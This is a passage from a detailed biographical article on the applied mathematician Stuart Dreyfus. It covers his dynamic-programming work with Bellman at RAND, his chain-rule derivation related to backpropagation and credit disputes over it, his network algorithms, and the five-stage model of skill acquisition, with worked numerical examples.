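# Stuart Dreyfus: dynamic programming, skill acquisition and the critique of artificial intelligence

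## Harvard, RAND and dynamic programming with Richard Bellman

Stuart Ernest Dreyfus is an American applied mathematician from Terre Haute, Indiana, and professor emeritus of industrial engineering and operations research at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1950s he programmed the JOHNNIAC, an early electronic computer at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. There he worked with the mathematician Richard Bellman on dynamic programming, a method that solves a multi-step decision problem by solving each smaller subproblem once and reusing the answers. He later studied how people acquire skill. He and his brother, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that no set of rules captures what a human expert does.

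| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1956 | Already writing on programming problems |
| 1958 | RAND paper on four algorithms for dynamic programming |
| 1962 | *Applied Dynamic Programming*, with Bellman; a separate paper on gradient methods |
| 1964 | Doctorate in applied mathematics, Harvard |
| 1966–68 | Departure from RAND |
| 1971 | First of his doctoral students graduates at Berkeley |
| 1986 | *Mind over Machine*, with Hubert Dreyfus |
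| 2002 | Article on Bellman and the origins of dynamic programming |

His dates at RAND come from indirect evidence. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, cites a 1956 text in which Dreyfus equated programming with allocation, so he was working on the subject by then. Staff charts reprinted by Ware (2008) in *RAND and the Information Evolution* list him as on leave in May 1962, on special assignment in March 1964 and on leave again in May 1966. He no longer appears by May 1968. Some web profiles, including Academic Influence's *Stuart Dreyfus*, mistakenly give him a bachelor's and a master's degree from Berkeley, which was his employer; his doctorate is from Harvard.

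### RAND and its computer

RAND began in 1946 as an Air Force project inside the Douglas Aircraft company and later became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Air Force paid for most of the work and wanted rules of action from it. Klein recounts that the problems in Bellman's early years there included planning strategic bombing and dividing scarce fissionable material among atomic weapons. RAND also gave its mathematicians considerable freedom to pursue a method beyond the problem that had prompted it.

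In 1950 RAND decided to build its own computer. A team had toured the existing projects and found most of them unreliable, so RAND copied the machine that John von Neumann's group was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and named the copy the JOHNNIAC, after von Neumann. It began running in the first half of 1953. Its first fast memory held 256 numbers. In 1955 the engineers replaced that with magnetic-core memory and added a slower rotating magnetic drum that held 12,000 numbers.

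According to Ware, most programmers in 1954 still wrote in machine language and "absolute octal", which meant writing each instruction as a number in base eight and giving the exact location in the store of whatever it acted on. If the programmer moved a table, every instruction that referred to it had to change. Jules Schwartz wrote the first assembler, a program that does this clerical work, in 1955, and Cliff Shaw improved on it in 1956, so Dreyfus probably avoided the worst of it. In the late 1950s rented IBM machines took over RAND's routine computing, and the JOHNNIAC became free for research. Nobody had to worry much about using hours of its time, which suited dynamic programming because the method fills large tables.

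Allen Newell, Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs on the same machine Dreyfus used, including one that proved theorems in logic. The 1962 chart puts Dreyfus in the programming team that served the mathematicians and lists Newell, Simon and Marvin Minsky as consultants to the department. By March 1964 an "H. Dreyfus" was also a consultant. When the brothers later criticized artificial intelligence, they were criticizing people whose work Stuart had seen up close.

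### Why Bellman needed numbers

Bellman, a tenured number theorist at Stanford, came to dynamic programming almost by accident while spending the summer of 1949 at RAND. A colleague there, Ed Paxson, suggested that he look at "multistage decision processes", problems in which one decision changes the situation in which the next is made. Bellman gives this account in his 1984 autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane*, which Dreyfus (2002) excerpted in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* for the journal *Operations Research*.

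In the best-known passage, Bellman explained how he chose the name "dynamic programming". He wrote that in the autumn of 1950 he wanted to hide that he was doing mathematics from the Secretary of Defense, a man named Wilson who hated the word "research". By his account, "programming" sounded like planning, and nobody could use "dynamic" as an insult. The dates in this account conflict, because Charles Wilson took office in January 1953 and Bellman had published under the name by 1952.

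The passages on method are more useful for understanding Dreyfus's role. Bellman first tried to solve control problems with the calculus of variations, the classical mathematics of finding the curve that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. He and two colleagues worked through dozens of cases and filled hundreds of pages. Simple constraints, such as a limit on the force an engine can exert, made the solutions very intricate, and a small change in a problem could alter its solution completely. He concluded that no one would ever find a uniform way to solve such problems by formula.

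Two things changed Bellman's approach. The first was the idea that the answer to a control problem should be a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The state is whatever one needs to know about the process at that moment to choose well from then on. A classical solution gives a single path, worked out in advance, while a policy still applies after a gust of wind has pushed the aircraft off that path. The second was the digital computer. Bellman had grown up with the view that numerical solution was "the last resort of an incompetent mathematician", but he came to believe that finding an algorithm that works in practice takes more skill than proving that a solution exists.

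Bellman had never been interested in numerical analysis before, so it was Dreyfus who turned the recursions into working programs in octal. He had to decide how finely to divide each quantity and what to keep in the fast store or leave on the drum, and to work out whether rounding errors would build up from stage to stage.

### How the method works

Suppose someone has *x* units of a resource, say money or trucks, to divide among several activities. Giving *y* units to activity *n* brings a return gₙ(y), and the total return is the sum of the returns from all the activities. The decisions could all be made at once, but it helps to make them one at a time. Each activity is then a stage, and the state is the number of units left.

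Let fₙ(x) stand for the largest total return that the first *n* activities can yield from *x* units. If activity *n* gets *y* units, x − y are left for the other n − 1 activities, and the best they can do with that is, by definition, fₙ₋₁(x − y). So

fₙ(x) = max over y of [gₙ(y) + fₙ₋₁(x − y)], with y running from 0 to x.

Bellman called the reasoning behind the second term the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it leads to. Otherwise, swapping in better ones would raise the total. When his colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman answered, "Of course not. It's not even precise." The principle requires the state to contain all the information needed to make the remaining decisions well. If the return from one activity depended on how much an earlier one had received, the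 state would have to include that earlier decision as well as the number of units left.

Take three units and three activities, A, B and C, with these returns:

| Units given | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With A alone, A gets everything, so f₁ is A's column: 0, 4, 6, 7. When B is added, each cell below is B's return plus the best return A can produce with the rest.

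| Units available | B gets 0 | B gets 1 | B gets 2 | B gets 3 | f₂ | Best for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | | | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 | | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 11 | 2 |

Then add C. All three units are available at this point, so one row is enough:

| Units available | C gets 0 | C gets 1 | C gets 2 | C gets 3 | f₃ | Best for C |
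| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 + 11 = 11 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 11 | 0 |

The best total is 11. Reading the tables backward gives the decisions. C gets nothing, which leaves three units for A and B. Of those, B gets two and A gets one. This allocation gives 4 + 7 + 0 = 11.

The last column of the middle table is a policy. If a unit went missing after C's turn, there would be no need to redo the calculation, because the row for two units already shows the best response.

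For a problem this small, listing every possibility is just as quick, because there are only ten ways to hand out three units. The recursion is much faster for larger problems. For example, there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 units among ten activities, but the recursion needs roughly 41,000 additions.

### The curse of dimensionality

The example has one state variable, the number of units left. Many real problems have several. With two resources to share out, the table needs an entry for every combination of the two amounts. The position and speed of a missile in three dimensions come to six numbers. If each variable can take 100 values, the table grows like this:

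| State variables | Entries in the table |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. On the JOHNNIAC, a table in one variable fitted into even the original 256-number store, a table in two variables would nearly fill the drum, and a table in three would need about 83 drums. A computer with 100 times the storage can handle only one more variable at the same fineness. Each entry also requires a search over all the permitted decisions, so running time grows with the size of the table.

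Much of the work that Bellman and Dreyfus did together consisted of ways around this.

### What Dreyfus contributed

In *Dynamic-programming algorithms and formulations*, a paper for RAND, Dreyfus (1958) discusses four algorithms for dynamic-programming problems, indicates where each applies, and discusses how to solve a particular problem with each. The recursion determines the answer but not how to organize the calculation, and on a small machine that choice could decide whether one got an answer at all.

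The same year, he and Bellman modeled how to make the most efficient use of several industries that depend on one another's output. *On the Computational Solution of Dynamic Programming Processes* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1958) reported that a simple device greatly reduced the computation for one class of these problems. A chapter of their later book treats such industries partly by searching the vertices, or corners, of the region of permitted decisions. When returns and constraints are all linear, some best decision lies at a corner, so the machine needs to compare only a handful of corners.

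That book was Bellman and Dreyfus (1962), *Applied Dynamic Programming*. Bellman had published the theory in 1957, and this book was about using it to compute numerical solutions. Its problems include loading cargo, replacing worn-out equipment, running a taxicab, shutting down a nuclear reactor and finding the climb that takes an aircraft to a given height in the least time. Several include flow charts for the program and numerical results from the JOHNNIAC.

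Much of the book's second chapter covers the Lagrange multiplier, which works as a price on a limited resource. When there are two such resources, the method puts a price on the second, subtracts the cost of what each activity uses, and solves a problem with only the first as the state. It then adjusts the price until the use of the second resource comes out at the limit. Each trial price needs a table of 100 entries, where the direct method needs 10,000.

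The small example above shows both why this method works and where it fails. At a price of 3.25 per unit, A does best with one unit (a net gain of 0.75), B with two (0.5) and C with none. This uses exactly three units and gives the right answer without any tables. The method fails if only two units are available. At any price between 3.5 and 4, total demand is one unit. Just below 3.5, B's demand jumps from zero to two, which raises the total from one to three. No price produces a demand of exactly two, so the method cannot find the answer in this case, but dynamic programming can.

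Another approach was to fit a smooth formula to fₙ and store only its coefficients instead of the whole table. *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, a 1959 paper listed in MaRDI's *Stuart E. Dreyfus*, belongs to this line of work, and the final chapter of the book covers the approach using polynomials. With ten coefficients per variable, three variables need a thousand numbers instead of a million. Six variables still need a million, so the method reduces the curse of dimensionality but does not remove it. It also requires fₙ to be smooth enough for a formula to approximate.

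It is hard to tell how the two men divided the work on the joint chapters, but the appendices are credited by name. Dreyfus wrote one describing the JOHNNIAC, one with M. Freimer on duality in mathematical programming, and a third, alone, on "successive approximations in policy space". The general idea is to start from a guessed policy, calculate its return from each state, change the decision wherever another would give a higher return, and repeat. Bellman had seen that this was often easier than solving for the returns directly, and Dreyfus's appendix turned the idea into a computing technique.

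Kaufman (1964) reviewed *Applied Dynamic Programming* favorably in the *Canadian Mathematical Bulletin*. He thought specialists would welcome its "wealth of information" and that its unhurried style also made it a suitable introduction for newcomers. But his review is short and mostly describes the contents. He does not discuss how well the methods would work on problems with many variables, which was the real test.

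### The doctorate

Dreyfus did all of this before he had a doctorate, and Bellman thought he should get one. In passages from his autobiography collected in Yu's *Eye of the Hurricane* (2024), Bellman describes using his influence to get Dreyfus into graduate school at Princeton. Dreyfus stayed a year and then moved to the applied mathematics program at Harvard. There he worked under Arthur Bryson, an engineer who studied optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system over time. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stuart Ernest Dreyfus* also lists Bryson as his adviser.

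He took the degree in 1964 with work on the calculus of variations, which Bellman had given up on as a way of getting solutions. In August 1965 RAND issued Dreyfus's 511-page report, *Dynamic programming and the calculus of variations*.

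## Gradient methods, network algorithms and the Berkeley professorship

Dreyfus was working on the calculus of variations well before he finished at Harvard. In 1962 he published *The numerical solution of variational problems*, a paper on computing the best way to steer a system when no formula gives the answer. Historians of neural networks cite it because it contains a short derivation of the calculation used to train such networks.

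The usual approach at the time began with the conditions that an optimal path must satisfy. These involve the state at each moment and a set of multipliers, which measure how much a small change in the state would change the final cost. Engineers knew the state only at the start of the path and the multipliers only at its end, so they had to guess the starting multipliers, compute the whole path, see how far off the end was, and guess again. On a long path, a tiny error in the guess could ruin the result.

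Henry Kelley, an engineer at the aircraft company Grumman, published a more forgiving procedure in 1960, which can start from any reasonable set of controls. Arthur Bryson, Dreyfus's adviser, developed much the same one at about the same time. The procedure computes the path the controls produce, works out how a small change in each control would affect the final cost, moves every control slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. *A Steepest-Ascent Method for Solving Optimum Programming Problems* (Bryson and Denham, 1962) described such a procedure for problems that also fix some conditions at the end of the path, such as the height an aircraft has to reach.

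Kelley and Bryson used the calculus of variations. Dreyfus showed that the chain rule was enough. This is the rule from elementary calculus that if *a* affects *b* and *b* affects *c*, the effect of *a* on *c* is the product of the two effects.

### Computing the gradient backward

Suppose a system passes through *n* steps. At step *k*, the control uₖ takes it from state xₖ to state xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). The quantity to be minimized, J, depends on the final state xₙ. The task is to find dJ/duₖ, the change in J per unit change in the control, for every step. These derivatives make up the gradient.

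Let pₖ be the change in the final cost per unit change in xₖ, with the later controls left as they are. At the end,

pₙ = dJ/dxₙ.

Anywhere earlier, xₖ can affect the cost only by way of xₖ₊₁, so the chain rule gives

pₖ = pₖ₊₁ · ∂f/∂xₖ.

The control uₖ also acts only through the next state, so

dJ/duₖ = pₖ₊₁ · ∂f/∂uₖ.

One runs the system forward to get the states, then works backward from pₙ. The p's are the multipliers of the older approach, but they no longer have to be guessed.

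In a two-step example, the control multiplies the state, so x₁ = u₀x₀ and x₂ = u₁x₁. The system starts at x₀ = 1 and should finish at 5, and the cost is J = (x₂ − 5)²/2. The initial guess is u₀ = 2 and u₁ = 3.

| Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Forward: x₁ = 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Forward: x₂ = 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Cost: (6 − 5)²/2 | 0.5 |
| Backward: p₂ = x₂ − 5 | 1 |
| Gradient for u₁: p₂ × x₁ | 2 |
| Backward: p₁ = p₂ × u₁ | 3 |
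| Gradient for u₀: p₁ × x₀ | 3 |

Both gradients are positive, so both controls should come down. Subtracting 0.05 times each gradient gives u₀ = 1.85 and u₁ = 2.9. The final state is now 5.365 and the cost is about 0.067. Another step of the same size brings the cost to about 0.011. The steps have to be small because the gradient only describes how the cost changes near the current controls. With a step of 0.5, the system would overshoot to a final state of 1 and the cost would rise to 8.

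With two controls, one could get nearly the same numbers by nudging each control in turn and rerunning the system. With a thousand controls, that would take a thousand extra runs, while the backward pass would still take about as much computation as one forward run. The backward pass needs less computation because it reuses answers, as in dynamic programming. Each pₖ sums up the effects of everything that happens after step *k*, so there is no need to trace them again for every earlier control.

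The method also avoids the curse of dimensionality. For the missile with six state variables, the table needed a trillion entries, while the backward pass needs six numbers per step. However, it produces a single path instead of a policy for every state. That path may also be only a local optimum, which no small change improves even though a very different path would be better.

### From controls to connection strengths

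A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a connection strength, called a weight, adds up the results and applies a smooth function to the sum. Its output goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

This is mathematically the same control problem. A layer is a step, the outputs of its units are the state, the weights are the controls, and the error on the examples is the cost. The two-step calculation above describes a tiny network, with one unit per layer and no curve, learning to output 5 when its input is 1. Network researchers call the backward calculation backpropagation.

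An engineer can choose controls for a single flight, but a network has to use the same weights on every example. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, handled this complication by joining all the examples into one large network whose output has a component for each example. The weights then act on one very long state, and the result is a standard control problem.

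The units also have to respond smoothly, which was an obstacle in the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early kind of network called the perceptron, wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, the same year as Dreyfus's paper. Yuxi Liu recounts in *The Backstory of Backpropagation* that Rosenblatt knew what the output units should have done but had no principled way to tell what the inner units should have done, so he used rules of thumb. His units were mostly all-or-nothing switches, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Dreyfus's formula would not have helped him unless he changed the units too. Bernard Widrow, who spent years on the same problem, later said his group would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, but the mathematics had been published in papers about optimal control.

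### Who deserves the credit

In his 1990 paper, Dreyfus credited the formulas to Kelley and Bryson and wrote that neural-network researchers had rediscovered them. He claimed only to have been the first in optimal control to use the chain-rule derivation commonly given in the neural-network literature.

The neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, agrees about the derivation and also credits Dreyfus with using backpropagation in 1973 to adjust control parameters. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, he calls them the "weights of controllers". The 1973 paper, *The Computational Solution of Optimal Control Problems with Time Lag*, is about control, although Schmidhuber's wording could suggest that Dreyfus was training neural networks. Engineers had also been adjusting controls along a gradient since Kelley, so the 1962 paper is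 the stronger basis for crediting Dreyfus.

Schmidhuber nevertheless gives priority for modern backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who described it in a master's thesis in 1970. The 1960s methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) points out that they did not address direct links across several stages, or the work that can be saved when most units are not connected to each other. Linnainmaa's method covered any network of differentiable operations. In 2014 Schmidhuber had allowed that such extensions perhaps "seemed obvious" to the earlier researchers.

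This difference matters more for efficiency than for correctness. If an early state acts directly on a much later one, one can include a copy of it in every state in between, and Dreyfus's formula then gives the right gradient. But carrying the copies wastes computation, and a large network has many such links. Dreyfus addressed links of this kind, in the form of time lags, in his 1973 paper, three years after Linnainmaa did.

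Liu judges the claims differently, separating priority from what he calls paternity, meaning influence on later work. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish to study how rounding errors build up in long computations, and hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s, so Liu gives him only priority. He gives both to Paul Werbos, who worked out the method for networks in 1971 and struggled for about a decade to publish it. He gives only paternity to David Rumelhart, who rediscovered the method in 1982 and whose 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous.

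Rumelhart later acknowledged the control literature of the 1960s but thought that "no one had really done anything" with it. That is unfair to the engineers who used it to compute flight paths, but it is a reasonable description of what had happened with neural networks. Experiments in the 1986 paper showed that the inner layers could learn useful representations, which no derivation could have established.

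By Liu's test, Dreyfus has priority for the simple derivation but little paternity, since Rumelhart reached the method by another route. Dreyfus did not invent the method or bring it to neural networks, and in 1990 he did not claim to have done either.

### Berkeley and network algorithms

Dreyfus moved to Berkeley after he left RAND in the late 1960s, and he gave Berkeley as his address on a paper published in 1969. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists eight doctoral students there, the last of whom finished in 1999. One of them, W. Brian Arthur, who graduated in 1973, became an economist known for his work on increasing returns. None of the eight finished between 1976 and 1990, when Dreyfus wrote *Mind over Machine* with his brother. The exact date he became emeritus is unclear.

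The 1969 paper, *An Appraisal of Some Shortest-Path Algorithms*, is about networks in the ordinary sense of points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. Dreyfus compared methods for five problems:

- the shortest path between two given points
- the shortest paths between all pairs of points
- the second-shortest path, the third-shortest, and so on
- the fastest path when travel times depend on the time of departure
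- the shortest path that passes through certain points on the way

Dreyfus identified good existing methods, improved others and pointed out errors in the literature. His own treatment of changing travel times had a gap. He adapted Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly picks the unvisited point that can be reached soonest and extends paths from it. The adapted algorithm works only if leaving a point later never gets a traveler to the next point earlier. This condition fails, for example, when an express train leaves at 8:10 and overtakes a slow train that left at 8:00. Kaufman and Smith (1993) examined the condition explicitly in *Fastest Paths in Time-Dependent Networks for Intelligent Vehicle-Highway Systems Application*.

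Dreyfus published his best-known result in this field with Robert Wagner in 1971, in *The Steiner Problem in Graphs*. The problem is to connect a chosen set of points, called terminals, using the smallest total length of links. The links may pass through other points if that shortens the total. For example, if three towns are each 3.5 kilometers from one another by direct road and 2 kilometers from a shared junction, connecting them with two direct roads takes 7 kilometers of road, while connecting them through the junction takes 6.

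For a large network, one cannot try every combination of extra points. With 1,000 points and 10 terminals there are 2⁹⁹⁰ combinations. Dreyfus and Wagner used dynamic programming instead. Let T(D, v) be the length of the shortest tree (a set of links without loops) that connects all the terminals in a set D to the point v. Follow the tree from v to the point w where it first divides or reaches a terminal. From there, it splits into two smaller trees, which connect w to two separate groups of terminals, E and F. By the principle of optimality, each of these must itself be as short as possible. So

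T(D, v) = min over w, E and F of [d(v, w) + T(E, w) + T(F, w)],

where d(v, w) is the shortest distance from v to w, and E and F are nonempty groups that together make up D. If D contains only one terminal, T is just the distance from it to v.

To connect the three towns, let D contain A and B, and let v be C. With w at H, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. With w at A, it is 3.5 + 0 + 3.5 = 7. No other choice gives a total below 6, so the algorithm picks the junction, H.

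The work grows roughly as 3ᵏn + 2ᵏn² + n³, where *n* is the number of points and *k* the number of terminals. The factor 3ᵏ appears because each terminal can be in E, in F, or outside the set under consideration. The cubic term comes from finding the distances between all pairs of points. For 1,000 points and 10 terminals, the total is about two billion elementary steps, which take a modern computer seconds. Adding points increases the work moderately, but each new terminal roughly triples the first term. The algorithm is therefore practical for large networks with few terminals, but not for those with 40.

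A. Y. Levin published essentially the same method in the Soviet Union in the same year. Erickson, Monma and Veinott (1987), in *Send-and-Split Method for Minimum-Concave-Cost Network Flows*, reduced the computing time for large networks with few links. Björklund, Husfeldt, Kaski and Koivisto (2007), in *Fourier Meets Möbius*, combined all the splits at once, which replaces the 3ᵏ with 2ᵏ when the lengths are small whole numbers. For 20 terminals, 2ᵏ is about 3,300 times smaller than 3ᵏ. Both improved methods still build up the answer over subsets of terminals, as Dreyfus and Wagner did.

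In 1977 Dreyfus and Averill Law, who later wrote a standard textbook on simulation, published *The Art and Theory of Dynamic Programming*. It was a textbook for students, unlike the 1962 book with Bellman. Students have to learn how to put a problem into the right form, which means deciding what counts as a stage and what belongs in the state. This is the "art" of the title, and the book teaches it largely through problems with solutions.

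### The papers with Mizutani

From the late 1990s, Dreyfus worked on neural networks with Eiji Mizutani, a computer scientist who was later at Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. One of their early papers, in 1998, dealt with problems in which the state has to include earlier moves. Mizutani and Dreyfus wanted a program to solve these problems without anyone specifying what it should store. They used a recurrent network, which feeds part of its earlier activity back in as a memory, and trained it by trial and error to find routes through small diagrams of three or four stages. It found the best routes, but it needed many trials even on problems that small. They returned to the subject in the *Annals of Operations Research* in 2017.

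Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) made practical use of the link to optimal control. In ordinary backpropagation the cost depends only on the final output. The more general Kelley-Bryson formula allows a cost at every stage and adds that cost's derivative to pₖ during the backward pass. This lets one train units in the inner layers toward chosen values as well. In the two-step example, adding a cost of (x₁ − 1)²/2 to pull x₁ toward 1 raises both p₁ and the gradient for u₀ from 3 to 4. Mizutani and colleagues tried the idea on a small industrial problem in which some inner units had specified targets.

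Much of Mizutani and Dreyfus's later work was about speed. A gradient gives the slope of the cost function but not how quickly that slope changes. Newton's method also uses this curvature, so it can often take much better steps, but it has to solve a large system of equations for all the weights together. Their 2005 conference paper, *Stagewise Newton, differential dynamic programming, and neighboring optimum control for neural-network learning*, showed how to get exactly the same step by working through the layers one at a time. Doubling the number of layers increases the standard method's work about eightfold but only doubles the stagewise method's.

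Dreyfus published a stagewise Newton method for control problems in 1966, but the literature usually credited it to a paper from 1984 or 1988. Most people were similarly slow to associate him with backpropagation, an efficient calculation he had also worked out for control problems.

The stagewise method has a serious limitation for networks. It passes curvature information through the state, and when a network trains on all its examples at once, the state contains every unit's output for every example. With 100 units in a layer and 10,000 examples, the state has a million numbers and its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Most people who train large networks still rely mainly on gradients.

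In 2010 Mizutani and Dreyfus used curvature to study why training sometimes stalls. On a plateau the gradient is close to zero, so a network can seem to have reached a local optimum when it has not. They found that near certain kinds of plateau the loss still curves downward in some direction, and on small examples, following that direction avoided the plateau. Dreyfus's most recent paper appears to be a 2023 tutorial with Mizutani on the art of dynamic programming and some difficulties with Bellman's principle of optimality.

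## The stages of skill acquisition, from pilot training to a general model

In the late 1970s the US Air Force funded Dreyfus and his brother Hubert to study how pilots respond to emergencies. A pilot in trouble faces a multistage decision problem, the kind Dreyfus had spent twenty years programming computers to solve. The brothers concluded that experienced pilots solve it very differently from a computer.

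### Two models of a pilot in an emergency

*The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) begins with a "nonsituational" model, in which the pilot follows rules. The pilot checks a list of context-free features, recognizable without any experience of the situation, such as altitude, runway length and whether the fire light is on. Each feature falls into a category, so a runway under 4,000 feet might count as short. Together the categories make up the state, and a rule gives the response to each state. If the altitude is 200 feet, the runway is short and the airplane is just above its start, the response might be to pull back on the yoke and advance the throttle. These are the movements of a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away to try again.

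This is a policy in the dynamic programming sense, and it grows in the same way. Ten features with four categories each give about a million states. Writing about training, the brothers made the related point that the more kinds of emergency the rules distinguish, the more facts a pilot has to check and the longer this takes.

In their "situational" model, the pilot remembers many typical situations, each tied to an action. A pilot might see an approach as a normal landing in a strong crosswind, with the nose turned well into the wind. If the pilot can no longer straighten the airplane and stay on a safe approach path, the pilot sees a different situation, one that calls for a go-around. Experience has taught the pilot which situations tend to turn into which others, so the new one comes to mind quickly.

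The brothers also described an intermediate model for less experienced pilots. These pilots recognize the general situation but still need a rule of thumb to choose an action.

The remembered situations need not match any actual flight. The brothers cited experiments in which the psychologist Michael Posner showed people distorted versions of a figure. The people later chose the undistorted original as the best example, even when they had never seen it. The brothers' more controversial claim was that pilots recognize similarity directly, without comparing features. They suggested that the brain might work something like an optical hologram, which can pick out a known object in a scene all at once. They proposed testing this by flashing Chinese characters at fluent readers. Complicated characters should take longer to recognize than simple ones if readers check features, but not if the brain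 works like a hologram. The brothers later dropped the hologram idea.

The Dreyfus brothers' most direct evidence about pilots came from an Air Force study by Joseph De Maio and colleagues. Instructors spotted abnormal instrument readings faster and more accurately than students did. The students seemed to scan the instruments in a systematic order, but the researchers could not detect one among the instructors. So the instructors were probably not just following the students' routine faster, though they could still have been using rules more flexible than a fixed scanning order.

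Dreyfus and Dreyfus recommended training pilots by getting them to imagine themselves in the emergency. They wanted instructors to say "You are" instead of "The plane is", describe the flight up to that point, and hold sessions in a mock cockpit. They expected training by rules alone to produce "at best, advanced novice behavior", but they had no results from pilots trained in the two ways.

### The five stages of 1980

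A year later the brothers turned the contrast between beginner and expert into a general account of how people learn a skill from instruction. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery.

The novice reads the instruments and moves the controls according to rules. After some real flying, the competent pilot begins to recognize what the Dreyfus brothers called aspects, such as being too high on the approach or close to a stall. An instructor has to teach these by pointing out examples, because they cannot be defined by a list of features. The competent pilot has guidelines for correcting each one but treats them all as equally important.

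The proficient pilot sees the whole situation in terms of a goal. On a landing, the pilot notices the position on the approach path more than the terrain beyond the runway, but that terrain suddenly matters if the approach goes badly enough to suggest a go-around. The proficient pilot still uses a memorized principle to decide what to do, while for the expert the situation brings the right action to mind. Pilots told the brothers that at this stage they no longer felt they were flying an airplane, only that they were flying. Mastery consists of moments when the expert stops monitoring the performance and becomes absorbed in it, without gaining any further ability.

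The brothers summarized the model in a table of four mental functions:

| Function | Novice | Competence | Proficiency | Expertise | Mastery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recollection | Nonsituational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
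| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

Exactly one function changes at each step, and each change depends on the earlier ones. The model therefore allows only five of the 16 possible combinations of four functions with two forms each. Someone who chose actions intuitively while still seeing the situation as a collection of parts would be a counterexample.

The brothers did not test this, but systematized performers' descriptions of how their perception had changed. They used flight manuals, interviews with pilots, Adriaan de Groot's research on chess players, and David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, which they adapted to language learning. They defended this choice by arguing that laboratory experiments can remove the familiar context that skill depends on. For example, one group of researchers found that in a laboratory, judges followed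 the published guidelines on bail and sentencing, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers.

They did cite one experiment with striking results. Peter Wason had shown people four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and asked which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people chose A and 4, or only A. In a 1972 version, people imagined that they were sorting mail and had to check whether every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp. Of 24 people, 22 chose correctly in the mail task, but only 7 did in an equivalent task with abstract symbols.

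This shows that familiar material can make reasoning much easier. It provides little evidence about the stages, because nobody in the experiment was acquiring a skill over time. People may also have been applying the rule about stamps, but more successfully. The brothers admitted they could not prove that the brain does not store aspects as rules, but they saw "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it does.

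### A new middle stage

The brothers revised the stages in *Mind over Machine*, where they also used them to argue that expert systems could not match human experts. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarized the revised version, and a later chapter added a sixth stage. Some of the names changed meaning along the way:

| What the performer does | 1980 | 1986 and 2004 | 2021 |
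| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies rules to context-free features | Novice | Novice | Novice |
| Also recognizes aspects | Competence | Advanced beginner | Advanced beginner |
| Chooses a plan to decide what matters | | Competence | Competence |
| Sees what matters, works out what to do | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency |
| Sees what to do | Expertise | Expertise | Expertise |
| Becomes absorbed in the performance | Mastery | Not a stage | Not a stage |
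| Looks for better ways than the usual ones | | | Mastery |

The new stage of competence covers a problem the 1980 version left out. As learners recognize more features and aspects, they have too much to attend to. They cope by choosing a plan and using it to decide what to ignore. A competent chess player who decides to attack the king, for instance, stops worrying about losing pieces not needed for the attack.

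Drivers leaving a freeway on a curved ramp show how the later stages differ. The competent driver considers the speed, the road surface and how urgent the trip is, decides that the car is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. The expert lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide.

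Emotion also enters the model at the competence stage. Beginners can blame failure on the rules they were given, but competent performers have no reliable rules for choosing a plan, so they feel responsible for the result. Dreyfus thought they had to accept this responsibility and relive their successes and failures without analyzing them. Those who stay detached and look for safety in rules will not get beyond competence. He wrote that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if" people absorb experience in this involved way.

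That is a strong claim, and his main evidence for it was research on nurses.

### Nurses and the problem of stages

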